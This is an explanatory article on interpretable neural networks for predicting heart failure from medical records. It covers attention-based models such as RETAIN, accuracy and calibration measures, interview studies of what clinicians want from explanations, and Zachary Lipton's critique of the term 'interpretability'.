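# Interpretable deep models for clinical prediction, and how clinicians can trust and check them

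## Patient records, risk models and what makes a model opaque

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Statisticians traditionally built these models by regression on a modest number of measurements. In the past decade or so, researchers have also trained deep neural networks on the electronic medical record (EMR), also called the electronic health record, which stores a patient's history of visits, diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. These networks can detect patterns over time that simpler models miss. But a clinician who receives a risk estimate of 24% from such a network usually cannot see what in the record produced it, and so has little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

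The main examples here are two systems from overlapping teams. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a network for medical records whose predictions a reader can break down into contributions from single entries. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) modifies that network and adds an interactive display. Both teams used their systems to predict heart failure.

### The record as data

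At each visit staff enter medical codes: standard labels, each for one diagnosis, treatment or drug. To a model, the record is a sequence of visits, and each visit is a list of codes. Networks work on numbers, so the researchers fix a vocabulary of codes and turn each visit into a binary vector, a row with one position per code, holding 1 if the code appears at that visit and 0 if it does not. Here is an invented patient with three visits and a vocabulary of only six codes:

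| Visit | Hypertension | Diabetes | Heart valve disease | Bisoprolol (heart drug) | Glucose test | Electrocardiogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The March visit becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A 0 means only that nobody entered the code. This patient almost certainly still had hypertension in September, but the doctor was focused on the heart valve and didn't enter the code for it. A row like this also has no place for the blood pressure reading or the glucose test result.

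Real vocabularies are much longer, even after pruning. Choi and colleagues used data from 263,683 patients of Sutter Health, an American health system, and merged about 14,000 diagnosis codes into 283 groups. With drugs and procedures, their vocabulary had 615 positions, of which an average visit filled about three. Kwon and colleagues, using Korean national insurance data, had 1,400 positions. Merging codes makes training practical but loses detail, since different diagnoses in the same group become the same input to the model.

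### Predicting heart failure

Supervised learning means fitting a model to past examples with known outcomes. To predict heart failure, Choi and colleagues used 3,884 patients diagnosed with it and 28,903 controls without the diagnosis, matched on sex, age and location. The input was each patient's codes from the 18 months before diagnosis or, for controls, before the matched patient's diagnosis. The label was 1 for patients with heart failure and 0 for controls. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels. The team fitted the models on 75% of the patients, used 10% to choose settings, and kept 15% for the final test.

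In this set-up, a patient counted as a case only after three encounters with a qualifying heart-failure code within twelve months. The model therefore predicts whether doctors will record heart failure, which is close to predicting heart failure but not the same. The researchers also chose the mix of patients. About 12% of their cohort were cases, while the worldwide prevalence of heart failure is 1% to 3%, according to *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2024).

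The simplest serious model for the task is logistic regression. It multiplies each input (here, how often each code occurs in the record) by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A person can read the fitted model as a list of weights. If hypertension has a positive weight, each additional hypertension code raises the total by the same amount, regardless of what else is in the record.

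However, counting discards the order of the visits. The invented patient has two hypertension entries and one heart valve entry, and would have the same counts if the visits had come in reverse.

### Recurrent networks and the hidden state

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps the order. It processes the visits one at a time and carries a summary, the hidden state, from each visit to the next. The hidden state is just a list of numbers; Kwon and colleagues tried lengths of 64, 128 and 256. In the basic version, which they set out in an appendix, the update at visit t is

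hₜ = tanh(W vₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here vₜ is the visit's vector, usually after a first step that compresses the long row of zeros and ones into a shorter row of ordinary numbers. hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. The function tanh squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last visit, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state and converts it into a probability, much as logistic regression does.

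Now follow the hypertension code from March. With an empty starting state, the three updates nest inside one another:

h₃ = tanh(W v₃ + U tanh(W v₂ + U tanh(W v₁ + b) + b) + b)

The March visit is v₁, in the innermost bracket. W spreads its hypertension entry over all the positions of the hidden state, where it adds to whatever the glucose test contributed. The network then uses U to mix all those positions, adds the June visit, and does the same for September. Every number in h₃ therefore depends on every code at every visit, and training doesn't reward the network for reserving a position for a single fact.

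The tanh function makes it impossible to isolate the March entry's share of the output. If the network mixed its inputs using only plain sums, a person could in principle undo them and work out that share. Suppose the March entry adds 1 to the sum inside a tanh. If the rest of the sum is 0, the output rises from 0 to 0.76, but if the rest is already 2, the output rises only from 0.96 to 0.995. The effect of the March entry therefore depends on everything else in the record, and no single quantity inside the network can be labelled "hypertension in March".

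This mixing of visits makes the model opaque, or a black box. An engineer can print every weight and every hidden state, but a person reading them still cannot trace how the record led to the 24%. The variants that researchers use in practice, such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add learned controls over how much of the old state to keep, but they mix the visits in the same way.

### Attention

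Attention began as a fix for a different weakness of these networks. In machine translation, early systems encoded each source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and produced the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, they let the model search the source sentence for the relevant parts before producing each word.

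The search is "soft" because the model uses every element of the sequence, but in unequal amounts. It first computes a score for each element. It then turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum (the softmax function). Three visits with scores of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model multiplies each element's vector by its weight, adds the results, and predicts from the sum. The scores are computed from each patient's data, so the weights differ from patient to patient.

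Attention weights appealed to people who wanted readable models because they appear to show which inputs mattered most. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that the alignments between source and target words agreed well with their own intuition. In the standard arrangement, however, the weights are applied to hidden states. The September vector already contains information from March and June, mixed in the way just described, so a weight of 0.67 on it does not show that what happened in September mattered most. Choi and colleagues identified this recurrence as the obstacle to interpretation, and designed RETAIN so that the recurrent part produces only the weights.

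### Measuring accuracy: AUC, average precision and calibration

The most common measure of a risk model is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, a model might predict risks of 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1 for four patients, of whom the first and third later develop heart failure. There are four ways to pair a patient who develops it with one who does not. The model ranks three of these pairs correctly and one incorrectly (0.35 against 0.4), so its AUC is 0.75. On the heart-failure test set of Choi and colleagues, logistic regression reached 0.79 and an ordinary recurrent network 0.87.

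Average precision instead starts from the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model has flagged. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each point down the list where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. The same four patients appear as an example in the documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used software library scikit-learn. The first patient on the list has the outcome, so precision there is 1 out of 1. The second patient with the outcome is third on the list, where precision is 2 out of 3. Each of these two patients raises recall by 0.5, so the average precision is 0.83.

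AUC and average precision can differ widely when the outcome is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis models, gives an example with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. A threshold might, for instance, catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. Among 100 cases and 1,000 controls, that gives 80 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 44%. Among 100 cases and 9,900 controls, it gives 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and precision drops to 7%. The AUC is the same in both groups because the model ranks patients equally well. Kwon and colleagues tested with ten controls for each case, so the average precision of 0.69 they report for a plain GRU network applies to that ratio. It would be lower in a general clinic, where cases are rarer.

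McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, use a proof to dispute many researchers' conclusion that average precision is the better measure for rare outcomes. Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). If a model ranks two neighbouring patients in the wrong order, correcting the mistake raises the AUC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but it raises the AUPRC more when the pair is near the top. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the model will be used. A clinic with room for twenty extra appointments a month mostly needs the top of the list to be right, whereas a screening programme that must not miss anyone also needs to find cases further down. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of patients in whom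 the outcome is more common.

Both measures depend only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing all four predicted risks by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.75 and the average precision at 0.83, though the model now gives its sickest patient a risk of 0.8%. The division ruins the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk develop the disease.

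*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows how miscalibration can affect treatment, using two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham had nearly the same AUC in a validation on two million patients, 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, would select 206. Heart-failure models fitted to a cohort in which researchers set the share of cases at 9% or 12% will probably also overestimate risk wherever the disease is rarer, unless someone corrects them.

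### Accuracy, mechanism and action

Whether a model is accurate, how it works, and whether a clinician should act on a given prediction are three different questions. People who argue about trust in medical AI often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Researchers can measure a network's accuracy by comparing its predictions with outcomes over many patients, without looking inside it. The recurrent network outperformed logistic regression on the Sutter data even though people could not interpret its workings.

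A correct account of how a model gets from a patient's record to a risk score can still mislead someone who takes it for medical advice. In the heart-failure model of Kwon and colleagues, the prescription with the highest average contribution per occurrence was bisoprolol, which doctors often prescribe for heart disease. This is informative about the model, and a cardiologist would find it reasonable, since a prescription for the drug indicates that a patient already has heart trouble. Deleting bisoprolol from the record would lower the predicted risk, but it does not follow that the patient would be safer without the drug.

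Whether to act on a prediction depends on the action and on the harm that mistakes would cause, and the model includes neither. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Operating extensively on everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians whom the developers consulted in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Two surgeons could therefore accept the same prediction of 20%, fully understand how the model produced it, and still choose different operations. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that good discrimination and calibration make a model fit to guide surgery.

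Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can stay accurate after hospitals adopt it and still do harm, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly on a demanding treatment, and doctors respond by withholding it. If some of those patients then die for lack of the treatment, their deaths count as correct predictions in the next evaluation.

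## Finding out what clinicians object to

A doctor who ignores a risk score may think it is wrong, or may believe it but have no way to act on it. Explaining the model could help in the first case but not the second, so developers need to know which one applies. Zachary Lipton, a critic of interpretability research, complained that few researchers ask doctors what they want. Several teams have now asked, mostly by showing mock-ups, not working systems, to small groups of hospital staff.

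### Interviews about alerts

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and ended with a mock-up of a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. The mock-up was based on a real model developed with electronic medical records from a Queensland hospital. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw recent vital signs and two lists of the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, each list produced by a different explanation method. For the first patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the second, it was in both lists but in different positions.

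The mismatch hardly bothered the clinicians. One senior doctor could think of many examples where different evidence had led to the same conclusion. Six of the fourteen said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and others might have agreed if asked, since the count includes only those who raised the point. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it is up to staff to find out what is going on with the patient. Both predictions in the mock-up were correct, so we can't tell from these interviews whether clinicians would notice a poor explanation and use it to catch a wrong prediction.

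Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once users have seen it perform. This is plausible but largely a forecast, because the eleven participants who had used decision-support tools had used none driven by AI, and the other three still worked with paper charts.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, had found similar views at a children's hospital in Toronto, where they interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians before introducing any model. The intensive-care group imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they were not worried about, and the emergency group imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model ranked as high-risk. The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the score, chiefly to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not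 expect a perfect model and would accept a less accurate one if they understood why it fell short. Whether they kept using a tool would depend on how often it had been right about their own patients.

Under time pressure, the clinicians also found little use for examples of similar patients, a common form of explanation in machine learning. Most of them already knew something about clinical machine learning, so they were probably more patient with technical detail than clinicians on an average ward would be.

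### Preferences, and agreement with wrong predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) deliberately showed clinicians wrong predictions. The study is part of ALFABETO, an Italian project whose models predict whether a COVID-19 patient in the emergency department needs to be admitted or can go home. Five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors in Pavia each judged ten real patients. For each patient, they saw a table of symptoms, blood results, other illnesses and X-ray findings from a single point in time.

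The doctors saw three explanations for each patient. One was a Bayesian network, a model readable as a diagram of linked probabilities. The other two explained an opaque model after the fact. SHAP gives each input a positive or negative share of the prediction, and AraucanaXAI draws a small decision tree that approximates the model for similar patients. The doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and how much it helped them decide.

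SHAP scored highest on both. The infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of cases, but the emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud during the task, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. The Bayesian network did worst, although it was the only one of the three that needed no separate explainer. Two doctors rating the same patients rarely gave similar scores, so there may be no single best explanation for clinicians.

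The doctors agreed with the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, though five of the ten predictions were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones on average. The two doctors who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time. Bergomi and colleagues reasonably see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. However, "wrong" here meant that the model's prediction differed from the hospital's actual decision during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these patients were borderline. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations caused the agreement.

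A small experiment on heart failure suggests that developers are poor at guessing what doctors will find useful. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, trained a neural network to predict death within a year from 31 features per patient, again without a sequence of visits. They showed 14 doctors various kinds of evidence about the network and asked 30 machine-learning experts to guess how an average doctor would respond. The doctors gave the lowest usefulness ratings to linear approximations, which are simple weighted-sum models that imitate the network, here one for each band of risk. The experts had expected doctors to value these about as much as decision trees. The doctors gave high ratings to information about how the team had trained the network, which the experts thought would interest them little. The doctors also seemed more confident when they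 could change a patient's features and see how the predicted risk changed. They were less confident after seeing the longest set of evidence than after some shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants before any of these results are statistically significant.

Linear approximations received a low rating but SHAP succeeded in Pavia, though both attach numbers to inputs. Clinicians may care more about explanations of the patient on the screen, which SHAP provided, while the linear models described a whole band of patients.

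In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference with a model much closer to RETAIN. The model was a recurrent network that reads a hospital patient's measurements over time and predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. At two American academic health systems, 39 nurses and physicians compared three types of explanation on five synthetic patients: attributions, which score each measurement at each time; counterfactuals, which show which changes would bring the patient below the alarm threshold; and rules, which list conditions sufficient for the alarm.

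After each explanation, participants rated whether it had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average ratings were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, so even the highest was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Physicians valued explanations more after seeing them, whereas nurses' views did not change. All five patients were at high risk, so the study did not test whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a false alarm.

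### Do clinicians reject opaque models as such?

Some survey answers suggest that clinicians object to models they cannot understand. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 445 physicians with intensive-care experience, and 87.1% wanted AI applications that the treating physician can comprehend. Only 8.3% of those contacted had replied, and 92% of the respondents held leading positions. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), a survey of academic physicians in the United States, 58.3% of the 144 who were not adopting AI cited insufficient understanding of it as a reason, and 56.3% distrusted its accuracy. "Insufficient understanding of AI" may also mean that they knew little about AI in general, which explaining one model's prediction would hardly fix.

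In practice, however, most physicians use AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which had 1,692 respondents, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, as the association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Many of these tools probably run on large language models, which are no easier to trace than a recurrent network. So clinicians do not refuse every tool whose workings they cannot see.

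Doctors who use AI may still not accept an opaque risk score. Their most common uses were summarising research and documenting care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026). A doctor can correct a draft note from memory but can't check a risk of 24% the same way. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026) reports that all 25 respondents to a survey in Luxembourg had used language models, but only five had used them to support clinical decisions.

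The interviews give more direct evidence about predictions. The Toronto departments already used early-warning systems or opaque decision tools that involved no machine learning, and one senior clinician there assumed that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out". A senior doctor in Australia would trust a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Clinicians seem to tolerate opacity when they can check the output themselves, or when they will examine the patient anyway before doing anything risky.

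### Which objections an explanation can answer

The simplest complaint is that the model's predictions come without reasons. A junior intensive-care clinician in Toronto said that clinicians can still use a number alone, but that it carries less weight in a decision than one whose meaning is clear. An explanation answers this objection, provided that it accurately reflects how the model works. However, a false but plausible explanation would satisfy the clinician just as well and be just as easy to repeat to a colleague.

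An explanation could be most useful when a model's prediction conflicts with the clinician's own judgement. A senior emergency clinician in Toronto expected to be nervous if a model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why. A list of contributing factors might show that the model used something the clinician had overlooked, or lacked something the clinician knew. Someone would still have to go back to the patient or the record to find out which judgement is right. Twelve of the fourteen Australians mentioned agreement with their own thinking as a source of trust, so a wrong prediction could also pass unnoticed if its explanation looked familiar. One junior doctor feared that scores would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition.

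Other clinicians believe the prediction but object that they can't act on it. Ten of the Australian participants wanted information such as trends in vital signs, not routine facts such as length of stay, a risk everyone already knows about. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of an alert about a patient who is already on the way to surgery. An explanation helps here only if it points to something staff can examine or treat. Even then, it gives them a lead to investigate rather than a treatment plan, as the bisoprolol example showed.

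An explanation gives little help to a clinician who wants proof that the model works in their own hospital. Nine of the Australians raised evidence and clinical usefulness. One doctor would trust a system more quickly after seeing it outperform clinicians in the same type of hospital, with similar electronic systems. Providing that evidence requires testing the model on local patients. An explanation can at most reveal a reason for doubt, such as the model relying heavily on a code that local doctors rarely enter.

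Clinicians who complain of too many alerts are objecting to how the hospital uses the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe earlier warning systems that sent many alerts when nothing in the patient's condition had changed enough to need action, even though experts had agreed on the threshold. Sepsis alerts are a familiar example. When the outcome is rare, most alerts can be false, and explaining each one would only give staff more to read. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts but miss more patients. The Toronto clinicians suggested showing a result only when the model is very certain, which works only if its stated certainty is reliable. Explanations have a smaller role. One junior emergency clinician wanted to understand the predictions so they could tell developers which conditions cause false alarms.

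Liability is largely a matter for lawmakers, insurers and hospitals. Healthcare Innovation reports that physicians in the American Medical Association's survey ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory steps that would build their trust. A doctor can record an explanation in the notes to justify a decision, but the explanation doesn't determine who is responsible if the decision harms the patient.

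### How to run such an inquiry

A team planning a heart-failure model for a group of clinics should interview the people who would receive the score and those who would do the extra work, probably family doctors, cardiologists and nurses. It should ask more than one group because views differed between nurses and physicians in the study by Brown and colleagues, and between specialties in Pavia. The team should also look for junior clinicians and people with no interest in AI. Rahman and colleagues recruited through former collaborators and their contacts, and Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already followed the field, so both probably missed some of the strongest objectors. Ten to fifteen interviews may be enough to collect the main objections, but not to estimate how common each one is.

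The first round of questions is best done before anyone builds the model, when an answer such as "I couldn't do anything about that" can still change what the model predicts. It is useful to ask clinicians how they now judge a patient's outlook and what they do when an alert surprises them. Some of the Toronto team's questions were more leading, such as whether seeing similar patients would be helpful. People tend to say yes to an offer of more information. The team's last question was better because they listed all the options and asked which would be most useful in the scenario.

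A second round needs a mock-up, shown if possible where the clinicians work and with only as much time as they would have in practice. For this model, it should show past patients from the same clinics as sequences of visits, with the outcome hidden. Correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases should be in mixed order. In Pavia, the wrong predictions all came last to avoid turning the doctors against the tool early on, but by then the doctors may have been tired or may have learned to trust it.

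Clinicians should commit to a decision before they see the score, after they see it, and after they see the explanation. For some patients, they should see only the score. Otherwise the team can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Bergomi and colleagues recommend recording decisions before and after each explanation, and asking clinicians how difficult each case seemed and how confident they were. A few participants can think aloud, which shows what they skip.

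Two researchers should then check each other's sorting of the answers and send the result back to the participants, as Rahman and colleagues did; eight of their fourteen participants replied. The developers could also write down in advance what they expect clinicians to say, as in Lahav and colleagues' study, which takes little effort. A third round, some months after launch, could test whether interest in explanations really fades with use.

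## Deciding what an explanation is for: Lipton's critique

Clinicians object to risk models for different reasons, and an explanation addresses only some of them. Zachary Lipton saw a related problem among other machine-learning researchers, who were publishing ways to explain models without stating what the explanations were for. His argument began in a KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), about the popular belief that people can understand logistic regression but not neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) then sorted the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models and the properties they thought made a model interpretable. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) criticized the usual argument for building such models for doctors.

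### The argument from the doctor's refusal

Lipton opens the later paper with an invented speech by a researcher who works with medical data. The researcher's network can give the right answer, but the doctors want to know why it thinks a patient has cancer. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Doctors will not act on a prediction that comes without an explanation.
2. Interpretable models supply the explanation that doctors want.
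3. Researchers should therefore build interpretable models.

Lipton shares the unease behind this argument, but thinks "the doctor won't accept it" is too vague a basis for a field of research. He asks what exactly doctors refuse, what they want instead, and whether any model could provide it. The interviews with clinicians suggest he was right to ask, since some wanted proof that the model worked in their own hospital, while others believed the prediction but could not act on it.

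Indiana University's *Is Opaque Reasoning Justifiable in Healthcare* (2025) gives a stronger version of the first step. It argues that people should not act on opaque reasoning alone, because they have a duty to verify its outputs. Doctors do have this duty, but they can often fulfil it without knowing the model's reasoning. For example, an ultrasound scan can reveal a weak heart even if no one knows why the model flagged the patient.

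Lipton rejects the claim that interpretable models give doctors what they want, because "interpretable" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for simple models, and others for models in which each parameter has an intuitive meaning or for any model that is explained afterwards. Sometimes the only evidence that a model is interpretable is an attractive picture. A doctor may want none of these. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users asked for concrete examples linked to the care context and never asked how the algorithm worked.

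Some demands are also beyond any model of this kind. Lipton writes that if bank customers insisted that a lending model understand what a loan is, no explanation technique could help. Likewise, a heart-failure model trained only on codes and outcomes contains no information about how a heart pumps blood, so no technique can extract it.

Even if doctors did want interpretable models, researchers shouldn't necessarily build them. The model that doctors accept soonest may predict less accurately than one they would accept later, which would harm patients. An interpretable model may also have the same flaw that made people want interpretability. Linear models, for example, are no better than neural networks at telling a real cause from a coincidence.

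### Five aims

Ordinary measures of accuracy use only predictions and outcomes. Lipton reasons that people who still ask for an interpretation after seeing these measures must want something the measures leave out. He finds five such aims in the literature.

Many papers give trust as the reason for explaining a model, but trust could mean several things. If it means only confidence that the model is accurate, a sufficiently accurate model needs no explanation. Suppose a clinic tests a heart-failure model on 10,000 of its own patients and finds it well calibrated at every level of risk. The clinic now knows how far to believe a predicted risk of 24%. Seeing the codes behind that prediction would not change the test results, whether the codes looked sensible or odd. A doctor who accepts these results and still wants an explanation must want it for something other than confidence in the model's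 accuracy.

The argument depends on the word "sufficiently". A model's test results are averages over past patients, and a doctor may know something about the present patient that is missing from the record. The clinic may also have changed since the model was tested. An explanation could help the doctor notice either problem, in which case its purpose is to find the cases where the average is a poor guide.

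Trust can also mean feeling comfortable with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no other use. Or it can mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which patients the model gets wrong. Two models could each be 90% accurate but misjudge different patients. If the first is wrong only about patients whom cardiologists would misjudge too, relying on it adds no errors. But a cardiologist should keep checking the second if its errors are on patients any cardiologist would judge correctly.

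Some researchers hope a model will suggest what causes a disease. For example, a simple regression might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, which scientists could then investigate. The association alone would not establish a cause, since an unrecorded factor could explain it. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines training images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call everything orange a basketball and still score well on test images from the same collection. Similarly, a model can use bisoprolol to predict heart failure because the drug is a sign of the disease, even though it doesn't cause it.

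Transferability means working in conditions unlike those of the training data. Randomly splitting one hospital's patients into training and test sets cannot show this, because both sets reflect the same local habits. Using a model can also change the conditions. For example, a pneumonia model may rate patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors have always treated them intensively. If doctors relied on that rating to treat them less intensively, their risk would rise. People may also learn to manipulate the inputs, as borrowers do with credit scores. If a clinic reserved appointments for high-risk patients, staff might enter more diagnosis codes for the patients they wanted seen.

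Lipton uses "informativeness" to mean giving a human decision-maker something useful beyond the prediction. He compares a bare prediction to the advice of a supervisor who names one conference when a PhD student asks where to submit a paper, and says no more. The student can't combine this answer with what she already knows. A diagnosis model could be more informative by showing the doctor similar past cases, even if they didn't show how the model calculated its prediction.

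The last aim is fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton's main example is the software courts use to predict reoffending, where a good AUC gives little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race. A heart-failure model trained on recorded diagnoses could have a similar fault. It might give low risks to people who rarely see a doctor, and its test results would look fine because their diagnoses would be missing from the test data too. People affected by a decision may also want to contest it, and Lipton argues that to do so they need reasons that could be proved false.

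### Three levels of transparency

Lipton then considers which properties of a model might serve these aims. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works, and he divides it into three levels.

A model is simulatable if a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A bedside score that adds points for age, blood pressure and three symptoms would qualify. A logistic regression on 615 codes, the size of the Sutter vocabulary, has too many steps, though each is only a multiplication and an addition. A doctor can follow one patient through a decision tree's ten yes-or-no questions in a minute, but the whole tree may have 1,024 endpoints, too many to grasp. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable, since a long enough list of rules is harder to take in than a small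 neural network.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The requirement for inputs excludes models built on anonymous or heavily processed variables.

Lipton warns that even a readable weight can mislead, and gives the example of flu and vaccination. In an illustration with invented figures, vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among 1,000 old patients and from 2% to 1% among 1,000 young ones. But 800 of the old patients and only 200 of the young have had the vaccine, so 8.2% of all vaccinated patients catch flu, compared with 5.6% of the unvaccinated. A linear model that includes age will give vaccination a negative weight, and one without age will give it a positive weight. A doctor who saw only the positive weight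 could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a single best solution, even on a new dataset. Deep networks have no such guarantee. This would matter more to a hospital that retrains its heart-failure model every year without an expert watching than to a doctor looking at one patient's score.

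### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanations give people information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. They are attractive because a hospital can keep an accurate opaque model and add the explanation afterwards.

Text explanations often come from a second model. Developers could train one network to predict heart failure and another to generate what a cardiologist would write about the patient. The second network might produce "high risk because of valve disease" only because cardiologists often write that, even if the first network did not use the valve code.

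Visualizations are pictures of what a model has learned. A common technique, t-SNE, arranges the long lists of numbers inside a network, called hidden states, on a flat map with similar ones close together. A map of patients' hidden states might show a cluster of people with kidney disease, which would suggest the network distinguishes them from others. The map would not show whether this distinction affects anyone's predicted risk.

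Local explanations describe how the model behaves around a single case. A saliency map of a chest X-ray highlights the regions where a small change would most alter the prediction. Another method fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the same case. Lipton cautions that these explanations are very local, since moving one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. If one patient's explanation shows that a code raises the risk, a doctor can't assume that it does so for the next patient.

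Explanation by example presents the cases that the model treats as most similar. A tumour model might show the five earlier tumours whose internal representations are closest to the new one's, all of them malignant. Doctors reason this way when they cite case studies to support a treatment. However, the Toronto clinicians found it of little use to see similar patients when they were under time pressure.

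In the 2018 version, Lipton adds that researchers had discussed the form and appeal of text and picture explanations but had no rigorous standard for whether they were correct. Some avoided the issue by asking people which explanation they preferred. The Pavia study asked doctors a similar question, and many preferred SHAP. That finding helps a designer choose a display, but the doctors could not tell whether the SHAP values were faithful to the model.

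### Lipton's conclusions

Lipton argues that whether a linear model is more interpretable than a deep network depends on which property we mean. The linear model is more algorithmically transparent, but it may be less decomposable because it often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to match the network's accuracy. To capture the order of visits, for instance, developers might have to add an input such as "number of new heart drugs in the last three months, divided by the number in the year before", whereas a recurrent network can take the codes as staff entered them. Lipton's earlier work on clinical time series found that linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks only by using such inputs and giving up decomposability.

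Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say which definition they mean. They can demonstrate a form of transparency directly by pointing to the property in the model. For a post-hoc explanation, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. Lipton has kept to this view. *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Lipton and Chai, calls interpretability a "waste-basket taxon", the biologists' term for a group that holds whatever fits nowhere else.

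Requiring transparency can also reduce the accuracy that patients need. Lipton thinks developers should give up predictive power only if they can justify it, and not because an institution is prejudiced against new methods. On the Sutter data, logistic regression ranked patients less accurately than the recurrent network, so a clinic that chose it for its readability would probably miss more patients at the same number of alarms. To justify the choice, the clinic would have to show what it gained from the readable weights.

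His last warning is that post-hoc explanations can mislead. If developers adjust explanations until users are satisfied, they may, intentionally or not, produce explanations that are plausible but false. Lipton compares this to admissions officers who attribute their choices to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a medical case involving IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, it recommended a drug meant only for cancers that have spread there, and cited a study showing that the drug worked. Even if the study was sound, it would not support using the drug in this patient.

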